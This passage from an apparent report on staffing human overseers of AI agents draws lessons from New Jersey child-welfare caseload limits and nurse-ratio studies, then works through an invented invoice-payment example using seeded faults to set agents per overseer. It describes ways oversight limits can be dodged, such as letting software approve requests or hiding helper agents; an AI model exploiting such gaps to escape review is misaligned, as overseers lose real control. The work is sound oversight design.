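The pandemic disrupted visits and may have reduced reports of abuse, so it could explain some of the changes in either direction. But some measures continued to worsen. *The 2024 Performance Report on the New Jersey Division of Child Protection* (2026), by the Staffing and Oversight Review Subcommittee, found that for seven years at least 90% of workers of every type had been within the limits. Yet the share of children back in care within a year of going home had risen from 9% to 12%. Only 68% of parents whose children were due to come home saw a caseworker twice a month, a smaller share than in the previous two years.

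New Jersey also improved training and introduced a new way of working with families, so its gains can't be credited to the limits alone. Its foster care population fell from 6,191 in December 2017 to 3,154 in June 2022, which made the limits easier to meet. The case is good evidence that an outside monitor with access to the data can ensure that a limit is kept. It also shows that quality can fall while the caseload figures look excellent, so a company should keep planting faults after it has set its ratio.

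Court enforcement ended in April 2023, when the judge dismissed the case after the state had written caseload limits into law, according to CSSP's *Progress of the New Jersey Department of Children and Families* (2023). The statute, as published in FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 30. Institutions and Agencies*, sets the limit as a statewide average of 15 cases per worker, so half the workers could have 25 cases and half could have 5 without breaking it. If the average goes above 15, the department must notify the legislature and publish the figure every month until it has stayed at or below 15 for 30 days.

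### Nurse-to-patient ratios

Nurse ratios are a closer parallel to a limit on agents running at the same time, because they apply to the patients on a ward now rather than to a list of open files. California adopted minimum ratios in 2003, and hospitals had to meet them by 1 January 2004. According to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*, research on whether more nurses improve results for patients has been inconclusive. One difficulty is that staffing rose across the United States. Registered nurses' hours per patient day on general wards grew by 22.9% between 2004 and 2011, so a simple comparison of California before and after its law could not separate the law's effect from the national trend.

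In 2016, Queensland, Australia, set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in only some of its hospitals, which allowed a better test. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients but had no required ratio, using records of about 489,000 patients from 2016 and 2018.

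| Change from 2016 to 2018 | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | 6% higher |

Patients' stays also shortened more in the hospitals with ratios. Across the hospitals, one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

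The government chose which hospitals had to comply, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed. This is still stronger evidence for a fixed ratio than the New Jersey evidence, because it has a comparison group and the count of deaths doesn't depend on how busy the person recording them is. It doesn't translate directly to AI agents, because nurses treat patients as well as watching them, and the study can't show how many lives they saved by noticing a problem sooner.

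### Ways around a limit

A limit on each person's workload gives managers a reason to move work where the limit doesn't apply. In New Jersey, local offices could have met the limits by giving investigations to other staff, so CSSP tracked this. In the first half of 2022, about 1% of investigations went to staff who didn't normally carry cases and 5% to caseworkers from other units. These small shares suggest that offices mostly met the limits without shifting work this way. An AI company could similarly stay within a limit by letting software approve requests that used to go to a person, but then nobody would review those requests. The remedy is to publish, alongside the ratio, how much work has no human overseer.

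Splitting or sharing cases causes a related problem. When a new allegation involved a New Jersey family that already had a caseworker, an investigator shared the case as a "secondary" assignment. In 2017, the state began including these assignments in investigators' monthly caseload reports, with a limit of 14 cases in total. With AI, a limit of four agents per person encourages teams to combine four small agents into one large one, or to rely on uncounted helpers. Limiting review minutes as well as agents makes both workarounds less useful.

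Employers can also meet a ratio with people who can't do the job. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* followed 138,133 patients on general wards. The risk of death rose by 3% for each day on which a patient's ward had fewer registered nursing hours than usual. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, with 626,313 admissions, found a larger increase of 8% for each day of low registered nurse staffing. In the first study, high staffing by nursing assistants, who have less training, was also associated with more deaths. Wards may have called in assistants because their patients were sicker or nurses were short, so the assistants may not have caused the deaths, but the result doesn't support the idea that extra staff help regardless of their training. For AI agents, someone should count as an overseer only after catching enough seeded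 faults in the kind of work they will oversee.

Some employers ignore staffing ratios. Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but about a third of the hospitals in *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* did not comply. A company can enforce a ratio for AI agents more easily, because it can set the software that starts agents to block any above the overseer's limit. Someone other than the manager who needs the agents' output should control that setting.

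### When the overseer is overloaded

Even a good ratio will sometimes be too high for an hour or a day. The company needs a rule that agents are slowed or paused at those times before anyone shortens the reviews.

The rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the overseer's willingness to complain, such as a request that has waited more than 20 minutes. The system would then start no new runs. If that isn't enough, it would pause the least urgent agents at a safe point, since an agent halted halfway through moving a database could do more damage than one that finishes. An unanswered request must never count as approved.

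Pausing agents reduces output and can mean missed deadlines. For some work, such as responding to a cyberattack, pausing is also dangerous, so the company has to keep trained people in reserve. Child protection agencies always need such a reserve because they can't pause their work with families. New Jersey therefore had nine "Impact Teams", each with a supervisor and three workers, who took on investigations in offices that had unusually many.

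If the rule comes into force every day, the ratio is too high.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company has 40 agents that read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. It counts every agent running at the same moment, including helpers. It most wants to prevent payments to the wrong account or for the wrong amount. It expects 20 such faults a month to reach its overseers and can tolerate them missing five, so its floor is a 75% catch rate.

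The company times its reviews, which average 4 minutes. Each agent sends 1.2 requests an hour and needs another 1.2 minutes of tracking, so it takes up 6 minutes of the overseer's hour. An overseer has 36 usable minutes in each hour, so the ceiling is six agents. At six, the overseer would have no slack and the queue would keep growing, so the company tests two, four and five agents per overseer.

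Six overseers work at each caseload in random order, and one request in 20 is a deliberately planted fault. Reaching 60 faults per caseload takes about 23 seven-hour working days.

| Agents per overseer | Share of review time in use | Average wait | Seeded faults caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 1.6 minutes | 54 of 60 (90%) | 80–95% |
| 4 | 62% | 6.4 minutes | 52 of 60 (87%) | 76–93% |
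| 5 | 80% | 16 minutes | 42 of 60 (70%) | 58–80% |

The company chooses four agents per person because the whole confidence interval for four is above the floor. This is a safer standard than requiring only the measured rate to be above it. At five, even the measured rate is below the floor.

Forty agents now need ten overseers, up from the seven calculated from time alone. Assigning five agents to each person would require only eight overseers, but they would miss 6 of the 20 monthly faults instead of 2.7. If an overseer costs $8,000 a month, the two extra people cost $16,000 and catch 3.3 more faults, or about $4,800 per extra fault caught. Hiring them saves money if the average faulty payment would cost the company more than that.

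Agents that handle payments above $50,000 take twice as much of the overseer's time, so each counts as two. An overseer can have four ordinary agents, two large-payment agents, or one large-payment agent and two ordinary ones. The company should still test the large payments separately, with a higher minimum for the share of faults caught, because the extra time doesn't guarantee that overseers will catch enough of them.

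One morning a supplier changes its invoice format, and review requests double for an hour. Four agents would need 38 minutes of review, but the overseer has only 31 left after tracking. Pausing one agent would bring the work just within the available time, but requests would wait an average of 32 minutes. Pausing two would cut the average wait to about 5 minutes and lose two of the day's 28 agent-hours, or 7% of that overseer's output. To keep all four running, the overseer would have to cut the average review from 4 minutes to 3.25 and would still have no slack.

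If a new model makes every agent twice as fast and the share of actions escalated stays the same, the ceiling drops by the same arithmetic from six agents to three, and at three the average wait would again be 32 minutes. The company should go down to two agents per overseer on the day of the upgrade and raise the number only after a new round of seeded faults.
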